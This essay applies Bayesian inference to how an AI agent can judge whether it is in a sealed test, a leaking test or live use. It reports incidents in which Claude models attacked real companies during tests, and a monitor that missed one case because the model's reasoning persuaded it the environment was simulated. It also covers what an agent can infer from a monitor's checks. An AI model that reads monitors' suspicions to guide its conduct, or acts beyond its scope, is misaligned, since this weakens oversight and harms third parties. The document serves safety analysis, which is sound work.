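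Treating every action as an intervention can also be wrong. Suppose the operator runs a cautious version of a model on live systems and a bolder version in tests, and the agent does not know which version it is. If the cautious version asks permission 80% of the time and the bolder one 40% (both figures are again invented), an agent that finds itself asking permission has evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, that it is on a live system. The cancellation proof does not apply here because the agent's rule for choosing actions depends on the situation. In general, an agent should use the probability that it would itself act this way under each hypothesis, and an imitator goes wrong by using the expert's probabilities instead.

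Theorists have tried to design idealised agents that treat their own choices as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learning agent, that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They found it hard to prove anything useful about how well such an agent learns. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead gives the agent starting beliefs that cover its own behaviour and the environment jointly. Neither approach gives a working agent a simple rule to follow. Treating its own choices as uninformative is probably the better default, unless it has a specific reason to think that its version or instructions differ between tests and live use.

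In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing whether current models take their own output as evidence. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. Some of the second prompts also contained made-up advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible.

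When the model received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly what Bayes' rule required if its earlier answer was hidden, but too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 if that answer was visible. The model could still see the question, so seeing its earlier answer gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. This is nearly the reverse of what should happen, because another model's answer could be independent evidence, unlike the model's own repeated answer.

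Models have at least some of the information they would need to avoid this. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open chat models read their own and each other's answers. Every model predicted the next word with more confidence when reading its own text than any other model's. A base model, which had learned only to predict text, showed no such difference. G. and Lindsey also wrote the start of an answer for Llama 3.1 70B, then asked the model whether someone else had written it. In the five topics they examined most closely, it gave probabilities between 56% and 99% that someone had. These results show that models can recognise their own output, but not that they discount it as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues' result suggests that recognition can make a model rely on it more. Both studies used short prompts and models much less capable than current ones. G. and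 Lindsey point out that an agent's context mixes its own text with large amounts of tool output, which they did not test.

### Keeping only the successes

An agent can treat its choices correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because part of the record is missing. Suppose it asks a tool to probe ten outside servers, and the tool reports only whether any of them answered. If the tool reports that at least one did, the agent may mistakenly treat this as a single successful probe, with a likelihood ratio of 3 and a posterior of 75%.

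The tool would have made the same report if any of the ten probes had been answered. The probability of at least one answer is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or practically 1, on a live system and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, in a sandbox. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so the agent should be about 51% confident that the system is live. Such a report quickly becomes weaker evidence as the number of probes increases.

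| Probes sent | Chance of at least one answer, live | Chance of at least one answer, sandboxed | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.94 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 51% |

The same line could justify a different belief if the tool were written differently. If the tool picks one of the ten probes at random and reports its result, the naive answer of 75% is right. If it reports that exactly one of the ten probes answered, the agent should be almost certain that it is in a sandbox, because nine failures out of ten would be extremely unlikely on a live system. An agent that doesn't know how many probes the tool sent should average over the possibilities. If it considers one probe and ten equally likely, both in a sandbox and on a live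 system, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 and the posterior is 60%.

Summaries of long runs can do the same damage. When software compacts an agent's context, as it did in the runs where Claude Mythos 5's stated beliefs shifted abruptly, the summary has to leave things out. Failed probes look like natural candidates because the agent doesn't seem to need them to continue its task. If every summary drops them, the agent will see a growing list of successes on any kind of system. After 100 probes in a sandbox, it would have about 30 answers on record and no failures. If it multiplied its odds of being on a live system by 3 for each answer, it would be almost certain that it was on one.

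The remedy takes little space. When the probes are independent and of the same kind, the likelihood of their results depends only on how many succeeded and how many failed, so a summary that records "100 sent, 30 answered" keeps all the relevant information. If the probes differ in kind, the summary needs these counts for each kind. It should also record any observation that prompted a query, for the reason given in the certificate example.

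### Searching until something turns up

The tool in the previous example sent a fixed number of probes, but an agent often keeps querying until it finds what it is looking for. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, which means looking at the data so far to decide whether to collect more. They have long argued about whether it invalidates the result.

With a full record, the agent should update on the replies alone, because the cancellation proof shows that the decision to stop adds no further evidence. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) discusses this result in terms of calibration. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes a simulation by Rouder illustrating it. Each of 40,000 simulated experiments stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or after 25 observations. The final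 odds were as well calibrated as in experiments of a fixed size.

Frequentist statisticians object because they want to know how often a procedure will lead to a false conclusion. Many of them rely on the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives the example of a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and then collects up to four more batches of data, testing after each one. Every extra test is another chance to get below the threshold by luck, so the false positive rate is higher than the stated 5%. The paper describes this as cheating when the researcher reports p-values, but as harmless when the researcher reports a likelihood ratio.

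For simple hypotheses, a likelihood ratio also limits how often the agent will be misled. De Heide and Grünwald cite a theorem which implies that an agent in a sandbox, starting from even odds, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 to 1 odds that the system is live, however long it keeps probing. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the actual chance is about 3.4%. An operator who runs thousands of agents may care about that figure because it determines how many false alarms to expect, but an agent deciding what to believe in the current run can ignore it.

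A better objection to optional stopping is that the agent's probabilities are often guesses. Suppose the agent assumes that sandboxes answer 30% of probes, but they actually answer 60%. If it sends exactly three probes, it will reach odds of 20 to 1 that the system is live in about 22% of sandboxes, those that answer all three. If it can keep probing until it reaches those odds, it will do so in about two-thirds of sandboxes. If the 30% were right, these figures would be 2.7% and 3.4%, so the stopping rule does little harm unless the agent's probabilities are wrong.

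De Heide and Grünwald found the same pattern in standard statistical tests. The odds stay calibrated on average over the researcher's prior, but many researchers use conventional priors that they do not believe. When they simulated data from fixed, plausible effect sizes rather than effects drawn from the prior, the odds were somewhat off with a fixed sample size and far worse with optional stopping. They also tested whether people believe one common prior for a coin's bias. They asked several Bayesians who were willing to use it for testing if they would take a bet that is favourable under that prior, and most refused. An agent could check its 0.9 and 0.3 in the same way before deciding to probe until it is sure.

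Suppose an agent probes one server after another until one answers, then forgets how many it tried. With enough servers to try, it will eventually get an answer both on a live system and in a sandbox, so the fact that a server answered has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the number of probes is evidence. If the agent starts at 50%, an answer on the first probe raises the probability of a live system to 75%, but a first answer on the second probe lowers it to 30%, and one on the third lowers it to about 6%. An agent that remembers only that a server answered should stay at 50%.

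The same problem arises when the agent searches through replies it already has. Statisticians use the term *adaptive data analysis* for choosing each new analysis based on what earlier ones found in the same data. Suppose an agent checks a log for 20 different signs that its surroundings are fake. For illustration, assume each sign appears by chance in 5% of live systems and 15% of sandboxes, independently of the others. The agent finds exactly one. Taken alone, that sign favours a sandbox by 3 to 1. But the absence of the other 19 is evidence for a live system, and the full record favours a live system by nearly 3 to 1. An agent that stops reading at the first suspicious line and reports only that line will be wrong about which setting its evidence favours.

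A finding is harder to interpret if the agent had no list of signs to look for and simply noticed something odd. It doesn't know how many other oddities would have caught its attention, so it can't calculate how likely it was to notice at least one. Its best option may be to write down what it noticed, work out how often this should appear under each hypothesis, and then look for it in replies it has not yet read.

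Even a complete record can mislead someone who summarises it carelessly. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that when the results so far determine where to collect more data, the average results tend to be too low, provided the collection method meets some natural conditions. For example, a clinical trial might give more patients the treatments that look promising early on. The extra data corrects the averages of treatments that started with lucky results, but treatments that started with unlucky ones get little more data, so their averages stay too low.

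Suppose a server answers half of all requests, and an agent sends a second request only if the first gets an answer. The agent records a success rate of 0% in half of its runs, 50% in a quarter, and 100% in a quarter, for an average of 37.5%. An operator who averages the rates from many runs will therefore think the server is less reliable than it is, although this doesn't affect what the agent should believe in any single run. In this case the operator can avoid the bias by dividing total answers by total requests across all runs, which gives 50%. Nie and colleagues offer a more general correction.

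### How language models choose their questions

An agent that chooses its queries badly may learn slowly, but it need not end up with false beliefs, because a self-chosen query cancels out of the update. The value of a query depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the reply. A standard measure is the *expected information gain*, which is how much the reply should reduce uncertainty on average. At even odds, the probe that gets an answer with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in the other has an expected gain of about 0.3 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the matter. A probe that gets an answer 90% of the time in both environments has an expected gain of zero.

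Models often ask useless questions like this. Grand and colleagues found that 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's in the Battleship games had an expected gain of zero.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models mostly choose tests that fit their current guess. It adapted a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples to find it. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people guessed something narrower and tested only triples that fitted their guess. Jhaveri and colleagues gave 80 puzzles of this type to eleven models, counting a model separately when it reasoned at length before answering. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it, and those that tested more contradicting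 triples tended to find the rule more often.

Instructions designed to make people consider opposites also helped some of the models. Among the six that reasoned at length, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among the five that did not reason at length, one instruction raised the average from about 19% to 25% and another lowered it to 13%.

Testing triples that fit the guess can show that the guess is too broad. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess and the answer "no" refutes it. The strategy fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, as it usually was in these puzzles. If the guess is "increasing by two", the triple 8, 10, 12 gets a "yes" under both the guess and Wason's rule, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. An agent that believes it is in a sandbox does much the same when it keeps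 checking whether its attacks work, because the attacks may work equally well on a live system.

An agent that understood this would be as uncertain after the "yes" as before. It would be misled only if it counted each "yes" as support. The puzzles record the models' guesses but not their probabilities, so we can't fully separate poor choices of tests from misreadings of the results. Kumaran and colleagues directly measured how Gemma responded to advice and did not find that it overweighted agreement. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma updated about 1.1 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule if the advice agreed with that answer, and about 2.6 times as far if the advice disagreed. The bias towards confirmation may therefore lie more in which questions models ask than in how they treat the answers, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

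Grand and colleagues addressed this by pairing the language model, which proposes questions, with a separate program that keeps a weighted sample of the possible boards, picks the question with the highest expected gain, and updates the weights after each answer. The program also helps decide when to stop asking and where to shoot. With this help, Llama 4 Scout's win rate against humans rose from 8% to 82%. The program retains the result of every failed query and doesn't count the model's choice of question as evidence about the board. However, the method requires knowing which boards are possible and what answer each would imply, and an agent on an unfamiliar network would first have to estimate both.

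## What it reveals that a monitor or operator chose the query

When a monitor questions an agent, or the agent receives the result of a check it did not request, the choice of query is itself evidence. Similarly, a patient whose doctor orders an unscheduled scan learns something before anyone looks at the images, because the doctor doesn't scan everyone and probably had a reason. The agent's own choice of query cancels out of the update, but a monitor may know more than the agent, so the monitor's choice has its own likelihood ratio. The agent should apply this ratio before it reads the reply.

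### A check the agent did not request

Suppose 1% of runs contain an anomaly, such as an internet connection left open by accident. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A monitor checks 2% of runs at random. It also checks the runs flagged by a detector, which catches half of the anomalous runs the random draw missed and never flags a normal run. An agent that knows this policy is told that the monitor is checking its run.

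The chance of a check is 0.02 in a normal run and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 in an anomalous one. The notice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 25.5, which raises the agent's probability of an anomaly from 1% to about 20%.

The check then returns "no problem found". It returns this with probability 0.3 if there is an anomaly, since it misses some, and 0.95 if there is none. The probability of an anomaly falls to about 7.5%. An agent that ignored the selection would apply the same likelihood ratio to its original 1% and report 0.3%.

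| Out of 10,000 runs | Anomalous | Normal | Share anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Checked | 51 | 198 | 20% |
| Checked, "no problem found" | 15.3 | 188.1 | 7.5% |
| Checked, "problem found" | 35.7 | 9.9 | 78% |
| Not checked | 49 | 9,702 | 0.5% |

Even after the reassuring result, the agent's probability of an anomaly should be over seven times what it was before the check. If the result is "problem found", an agent that ignores the fact that the monitor chose the query will put the probability at 12% instead of 78%. An agent that hears nothing from the monitor also learns a little, because its probability of an anomaly halves.

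The agent would do better still if it knew why the monitor picked its run. Of the 249 checks, 200 are random, and only two of those involve an anomaly. If the monitor says the check is random, the agent should return to its 1% estimate, then lower it to 0.3% after "no problem found". If the monitor says the detector picked the run, there is certainly an anomaly, whatever the check finds. A real detector would also pick some normal runs. If this one picked 1% of the normal runs that the random draw missed, the notice would raise the probability of an anomaly to about 15%, and "no problem found" would lower it to about 5%.

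An operator that doesn't want its checks to reveal its suspicions can order more random checks. If the monitor checked half of all runs at random and kept using its detector, notice of a check would raise the probability of an anomaly only from 1% to 1.5%.

### Counting the trigger twice

An agent may already have seen whatever triggered the monitor's check. Suppose the monitor orders extra checks whenever a certain warning appears in a run's log, which happens in half of anomalous runs and 1% of normal ones. An agent that reads the warning should multiply its odds of an anomaly by 50, which raises the probability from 1% to 34%. It should stay at 34% when the notice of a check arrives, because the monitor checks every run with that warning. An agent that had not seen the warning should multiply its odds by about 17 on receiving the notice, but an agent that did so after already counting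 the warning would wrongly end up at 90%.

The result of the check can also repeat the warning that prompted it. If the check only reruns the detector, it will return the same warning whether or not anything is wrong. The agent should therefore ask what the check examined that the detector did not.

When a monitor suspects an anomaly and asks the agent how likely one is, the agent may infer the suspicion from the question and say 20% when it would otherwise have said 1%. If the monitor takes this answer as confirmation, it counts its own suspicion twice.

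This effect can make a set of answers inconsistent even when each one is correct. Suppose exactly one of ten hosts is faulty, and the agent thinks that a monitor is five times as likely to ask about the faulty host as about any particular other host. If the monitor asks whether host 4 is faulty, the agent should give a probability of 36% instead of 10%. If the monitor asks ten fresh copies of the agent about a different host each, every copy will answer 36%, and the answers will add up to 360% instead of 100%. Each answer is correct given that the monitor asked that copy about that host. The monitor can avoid the problem by telling every copy that it is asking about all ten hosts, because being asked about a host is then no evidence that it is faulty.

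### What the chooser is trying to do

A monitor that selects what to tell the agent may be choosing at random, trying to help, pursuing its own interests or trying to mislead. Suppose a network has six hosts, three of which handle billing. The agent considers it equally likely that only the billing hosts are production systems and that all six are. The monitor truthfully names two production hosts, both of which handle billing. If all six are production systems, the monitor could have named any of 15 pairs, three of which consist only of billing hosts.

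| How the monitor chose the pair | Probability of this pair if only billing is production | Probability if all six are | Posterior for "only billing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew two of the six hosts, then looked up their status | 1/15 | 1/15 | 50% |
| Drew two of the production hosts | 1/3 | 1/15 | 83% |
| Chose a pair to teach the agent the truth | 1/3 | 1/27 | 90% |
| Chose a pair to suggest that few hosts are production | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |

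Psychologists call the method in the top row weak sampling. The monitor drew the hosts without regard to their status, so the probability of the draw cancels when the two hypotheses are compared. That leaves only the status of the two hosts, which is the same under both hypotheses. Drawing from the production hosts is strong sampling, which *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* defines as drawing examples uniformly from those that fit the true hypothesis. The paper credits the idea to work by Tenenbaum and Griffiths and by Shafto and colleagues. If a hypothesis h covers |h| cases, each example has probability 1/|h| under it, so each further example favours the narrower hypothesis.

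The effect can be very large. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, a learner hears that wolves and dogs produce a substance called leptine. If someone drew both names from a list of leptine-producing animals, the probability of drawing them is 1/36 × 1/35 if the list contains 36 canines, and 1/5,000 × 1/4,999 if it contains 5,000 mammals. The draw therefore favours the canine list by nearly 20,000 to 1. If someone picked the two animals first and then tested them, the ratio is 1, so the result favours neither list.

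A helpful monitor also considers what the agent will conclude. Shafto and Goodman (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, analyse teaching by examples together with learning from them, since each side reasons about the other. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) gives the usual formula for the teacher:

P(teacher shows d | h) = P(learner believes h | d)^α / Σ P(learner believes h | d′)^α

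where the sum runs over every example d′ that the teacher could show. At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows it increasingly favours the examples that best convey h. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random draws of even numbers, with replacement, from a finite list. A good teacher would show {2, 18, 202}, because a learner who saw {2, 2, 2} would probably conclude that "even" means "the number 2".

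The table uses α = 1. An agent that takes the names at face value gives "all six" a probability of 1/2 after hearing a billing pair and 1 after any other pair. If all six hosts are production, the three billing pairs get a weight of 1/2 each and the other twelve get 1 each, for a total of 13.5. The monitor then names this billing pair with probability 0.5/13.5 = 1/27. A perfect teacher would never name a billing pair if all six were production, so an agent that heard one could be certain that only billing is production.

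An agent can draw such strong conclusions only if the monitor knows the truth and is answering the question the agent has in mind. A helpful monitor that wanted to point out the two most fragile hosts might name two billing hosts even if all six were production. An agent unsure about this should average over the monitor's possible purposes, and will usually end up well below 90%.

Missing examples can also be evidence. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* compares two models of a learner who never hears a certain kind of sentence. A learner who assumes strong sampling gives such a sentence a probability near zero, while one who assumes weak sampling concludes nothing from its absence. Suppose an operator gives an agent 50 examples of permitted commands, none of which deletes anything, and suppose deletions would make up 5% of permitted uses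 if they were allowed. If the operator drew the examples from all permitted uses, the chance of seeing no deletions would then be about 8%, so their absence suggests that deletion is forbidden. If the examples are commands that the agent proposed, the absence shows only that it never proposed a deletion.

### Choosers with interests of their own

The monitor in the table's last row wants the agent to believe that few hosts are production. It names two billing hosts under both hypotheses, so its message is true but doesn't help the agent decide between them. A monitor that wanted the agent to keep away from the whole network would name a non-billing host if it truthfully could. From that monitor, the same two names would prove that only billing hosts are production. The agent therefore needs to know what the source wants it to believe.

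Filtered evidence is a common name for evidence from a source that passes on only the truths that serve its purpose. An agent cannot detect the filter by checking the source's accuracy. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), people are skilled at tracking how accurate their informants are, a skill that develops early in childhood. This skill does not protect them against filtered evidence, because everything the source tells them is true.

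A filter can still reveal a lot. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that an interested source may disclose everything, a result now known as unravelling. Suppose a contractor builds sandboxes and has an auditor's score for each one, from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The contractor can show or withhold the score, and it wants the agent to think highly of the sandbox. If the agent assumed that withheld scores averaged 3, contractors with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs. The withheld scores would then range from 1 to 3 and average 2, so contractors with a 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so contractors with a 2 would also show theirs, and only those with a 1 would gain nothing by showing their score.

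The argument holds only if the contractor cannot forge a score and can show a real one at no cost. The agent must know that the contractor has a score and which way the contractor wants to influence its opinion. The contractor must also expect the agent to reason like this. If half of all contractors never had an audit and cannot prove it, those with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and pass for one of them. Silence then implies an expected score of about 2.6, only slightly below the 3 the agent first expected. Agents will often be in this position because they don't know which checks anyone ran.

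Many sources are partly helpful and partly self-interested. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model in which the speaker weighs two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

An altruistic speaker has λ = 1 and a selfish one has λ = 0. The speaker tends to say whatever leads a trusting listener to the action with the best joint reward, and a vigilant listener works backwards from what it hears. Suppose a contractor says that a sandbox is sealed. The agent gains 1 by using a sealed sandbox and loses 1 by using a leaky one, while the contractor gains 1 if the agent uses it either way. If the speaker is moderately consistent (β = 2 in the model), the likelihood ratio in favor of the sandbox being sealed is 7.4 when the speaker is altruistic, 1.8 when λ = 1/2, and 1 when the speaker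 is selfish. The payoffs are invented, but they show that a half-altruistic source can provide little evidence.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether language models make such adjustments. In a counting game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards another player's answer if they secretly observed it than if the player offered it as advice. In short scenarios that varied the speaker's payment and closeness to the listener, judgments correlated with the rational model at above 0.78 for models without extended reasoning and between 0.32 and 0.72 for reasoning models. On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation was below 0.2. Prompts that drew attention to intentions and incentives improved the results. These models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The lower correlation on real segments than in short scenarios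 is more worrying, because an agent at work usually has to pick out a source's motives from a lot of irrelevant text.

The agent can give more weight to what it can check. As *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out, any source can claim to be competent or well-meaning, so such claims carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's. The listener can judge checkable content on its merits. In the study, users push an agent towards wrong answers on questions it got right and towards right answers on questions it got wrong, so an agent cannot do well by always giving in or always holding firm. The study also measures whether the agent concedes more readily as the pressure grows, even though a stronger appeal adds no information about the answer. But checking that a statement is true does not correct for how it was selected. The agent could confirm that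 both billing hosts are production systems and still not know whether the other hosts are.

### Choosers that want to mislead

An adversary selects evidence as carefully as a teacher does, because well-chosen examples steer a learner more efficiently than random ones. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) considers a learner trying to locate a boundary between 0 and 1. With n random examples, the learner's error shrinks roughly as 1/n. A teacher who knows the boundary can make the error small with only two examples, one just below the boundary and one just above it. The paper notes that an attacker could use the same methods to design "poisonous training examples", and that the theory measures both the power and the limits of such an attacker.

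In the six-host example, an adversary that cannot lie would name a billing pair whether all six hosts were production or only billing was, because in the second case it could not truthfully name any other pair. The agent should therefore stay at 50%. An adversary that can lie is harder to model, because its best choice depends on how the agent updates. If the agent treats a billing pair as evidence for "only billing", the adversary will name one when all six hosts are production. If the agent learns to read the message the opposite way, the adversary can reverse its choice too. The agent is safest ignoring what such an adversary says and relying on queries that the agent chooses itself and whose replies the adversary cannot alter.

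### The message that broke off

An agent can rarely list everything that a monitor might have said. A problem devised by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which Grove and Halpern (2013) retell and analyse in *Probability Update*, shows why this matters. Judy Benjamin, a soldier on exercises with the Blue Army, is lost. Her map is divided into Blue and Red halves, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she considers the four areas equally likely. Her headquarters radios that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. Then the radio fails. The problem is to work out how likely it now is that she is in Blue territory.

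Van Fraassen found that his audiences overwhelmingly answered 1/2. The message seems to concern only how to divide the Red half, so the two Red areas should get probabilities of 3/8 and 1/8 and the two Blue areas stay at 1/4 each.

A well-known general rule, *relative-entropy updating* (also called cross-entropy updating), gives a different answer. It treats the message as a constraint on Judy's beliefs and selects the distribution P′ that satisfies the constraint and is closest to her old distribution P, where the distance is Σ P′(w) log(P′(w)/P(w)). After the message she heard, her probability of being in Blue territory is about 53%. It would be 59% for odds of 9 to 1, and it approaches 2/3 as the odds become extreme.

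The rule raises the probability of Blue territory for any odds except 1 to 1. If Judy knew that a message with some other odds was coming, she would have to become more confident, even before hearing it, that she was in Blue territory. The naive update had the same fault in the three-host example.

The intuitive answer also has a difficulty, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. Suppose headquarters were certain that Judy would be in the Headquarters Company area if she were in Red territory. Its message would then seem to rule out Red's Second Company area. Three equally likely areas would remain, two of them Blue, so the answer should be 2/3. A rule that gives 1/2 for all other odds would have to jump to 2/3 when headquarters is certain. Van Fraassen took this as a refutation of the intuitive answer.

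Grove and Halpern defend the intuitive answer by treating the message as a true report of headquarters' beliefs. They have Judy start with a uniform distribution over all the ways headquarters might divide its probability among the four areas. She assumes headquarters would always have reported its odds within Red territory and nothing else, and she adopts its beliefs, averaged over her uncertainty about them. Headquarters' odds within Red territory are then independent of its probability for Blue territory, so her probability for Blue territory stays at 1/2 whatever odds she hears.

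They avoid the jump by reading even an extreme message as a rounded number. The message "Almost certainly the Headquarters Company area, if you are in Red" leaves Judy at 1/2. If headquarters had instead reported an almost zero probability for Red's Second Company area, the same starting assumptions would take her to 2/3. Both messages practically rule out the same area, but Judy learns different things from them because they answer different questions.

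Grove and Halpern acknowledge that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. "Uniform" has no unique meaning here, and other reasonable starting distributions could give different answers. The assumption about what else headquarters might have said is even more fragile. If headquarters could have sent any message, Judy might infer that it sent the most important fact it had. For example, suppose headquarters opens with advice about Red territory 80% of the time when she is in Red and 40% of the time when she is in Blue (again, invented figures). Hearing such advice would then lower her probability of being in Blue to 1/3. But the radio died in the middle of the message, so she doesn't know what else headquarters was about to say.

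Grünwald and Halpern add that Judy could hardly have listed the possible messages before she made contact. They also show that relative-entropy updating can't replace such a list. They consider two possible messages, each giving probabilities for the same two overlapping sets of worlds. Unless one of a message's probabilities already implies the other, relative-entropy updating gives a different answer from conditioning on having received the message, whatever process produced the messages. For the Judy Benjamin problem itself, they cite Seidenfeld's proof that no account of the process can reproduce the rule's answer.

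A mechanical rule is attractive because it always gives an answer, while the search for a suitable model of the speaker may give several or none. Grove and Halpern accept that minimizing relative entropy may suit some family of problems, though they don't know which. The case against using it here seems strong even to someone who doubts Grove and Halpern's solution, because it shifts beliefs in the same direction whatever the message. An agent whose monitor says "if this is a live system, the database is probably on host 1" should at least ask why the monitor brought up live systems.

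### Approval and silence

When an agent asks its operator for permission, its wording affects how much it can learn from the answer. Suppose the agent wants to upload a package and thinks it 80% likely that the package registry is a mock-up. It asks, "May I upload the package to the exercise registry?" The question presupposes that the registry is part of the exercise, so the operator approves 95% of such requests whether or not the registry is real. Approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the agent should stay at 80%.

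Now suppose the agent writes that the registry has shown a genuine-looking certificate and might be the public one. The operator investigates, then approves 90% of the time if the registry is a mock-up and 5% of the time if it is public. Approval raises the agent's probability of a mock-up to 99%, and refusal lowers it to 30%. These rates are invented, but the two requests differ whatever the exact values, because an operator who relies on the agent's description can only repeat what the agent already believes.

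Programs that review an agent's work can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on three of its recorded incidents. The monitors caught two but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. If an agent learned that a monitor of this kind had cleared its run, it should not treat the verdict as independent support for its belief that the environment was simulated.

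Silence is evidence of consent only if an objection would have reached the agent. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its plan would harm someone, and it announces that it will go ahead in ten minutes unless the operator objects. Suppose also that an operator who reads the message in time objects to 90% of harmful plans and to no harmless ones.

| Chance that the operator reads the message in time | Probability of harm after silence |
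|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 95% | 3.5% |

The agent can get better evidence by asking for an explicit yes, since an operator who never saw the message cannot send one. It can also find out beforehand whether anyone is reading.

Operators can also be silent by leaving out an instruction. In the incidents Anthropic studied, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. The lack of a prohibition did not support this assumption. People who believe a test has no internet access have little reason to forbid attacks on outside companies, so they would probably leave out such a rule even if they strongly opposed the attacks. Claude also could not learn anything from the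 lack of objections during the runs, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, because no human sent messages between its actions.

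## What a reply shows about whether the situation is real

The examples so far have mostly given the agent two possibilities, a live system and a sandbox. The runs in which Claude models attacked real companies were a third kind of situation. The operator had set up a test that it believed was sealed, but the agent could reach the internet. An agent judging whether its situation is real therefore needs three hypotheses. In a *sealed test*, everything the agent can reach is part of the exercise. In a *leaking test*, the task is still an exercise, but the agent can reach real systems without the operator knowing. In *live use*, both the task and the systems are real.

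These hypotheses combine two questions: whether the task is a test and whether the systems are real. Evidence on one may have no bearing on the other. If an agent in a leaking test finds overwhelming evidence that it is being tested, it has learned nothing about whether its next command will damage someone's server.

### What the operator's statement can show

Suppose the prompt states that the agent has no internet access. This is good evidence against live use, where operators seldom write it. But operators write it when they believe it, and they believe it just as firmly in a leaking test, where the agent has access by mistake, as in a sealed one. If the statement appears equally often in both kinds of test, its likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the agent can judge whether the test leaks only from how often tests are misconfigured.

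The table uses invented rates. Half of two million runs are tests, and one test in 1,000 leaks. The statement appears in 90% of tests and in one live run in 10,000, where, for example, a user has described a real target as an exercise. The agent then requests a page from a public package index and receives one with a convincing certificate and thousands of current entries. The real internet always gives this reply, but only one sealed test in 10,000 contains a replica detailed enough to give it.

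| Situation | All runs | Prompt states "no internet access" | The reply also arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | 999,000 | 899,100 | 90 |
| Leaking test | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Live use | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |

The statement raises the probability of a test from 50% to 99.99%, but it doesn't change the share of tests that leak, which is one in 1,000. The reply then arrives in 900 leaking tests and 90 sealed ones, so it favours the real internet by 10 to 1. The reply also makes live use more likely, raising it from one run in 9,000 after the statement to 9% of the runs in which the reply arrives. An agent that had already ruled out live use would miss this increase.

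A leak was very unlikely to begin with, but a replica this good was ten times less likely, so the agent has to compare the two rather than reject a leak for being improbable. Its conclusion is only as reliable as its estimates of those two probabilities. If one sealed test in 100 had such a replica, the last column would contain about 9,000 sealed tests, and after the same reply a sealed test would be 10 times as likely as a leaking one.

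Some statements do provide evidence about leaks. Suppose the operator writes that it tried to open an outside connection that morning and failed, and that this check exposes 95% of leaks. Only 45 of the 900 leaking tests would come with such a statement, and the odds after the reply would be 2 to 1 in favour of a sealed test. The operator's confidence is evidence of a seal only to the extent that the operator would have been less confident if the test leaked.

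Neither rate is easy to estimate. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation. Those six runs don't give a misconfiguration rate, because the connection may have been open in other runs without a break-in. The review also missed some transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found later and which included a fourth incident. All four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, so leaks probably cluster, and an average over all tests would be too low for that partner's tests and too high for most others.

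The replica rate depends on how the test works. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* uses a version of Petri, an auditing tool in which an evaluating language model writes the user's messages and the output of every tool for the model under test. The evaluating model can make up a package index page when the agent asks for it, so nobody has to build a replica in advance. It also writes the result of any check the agent runs, so even a clever check can't settle whether the situation is real. In a test that runs on working machines, someone has to build whatever the agent finds there, so a rate like one in 10,000 is more plausible.

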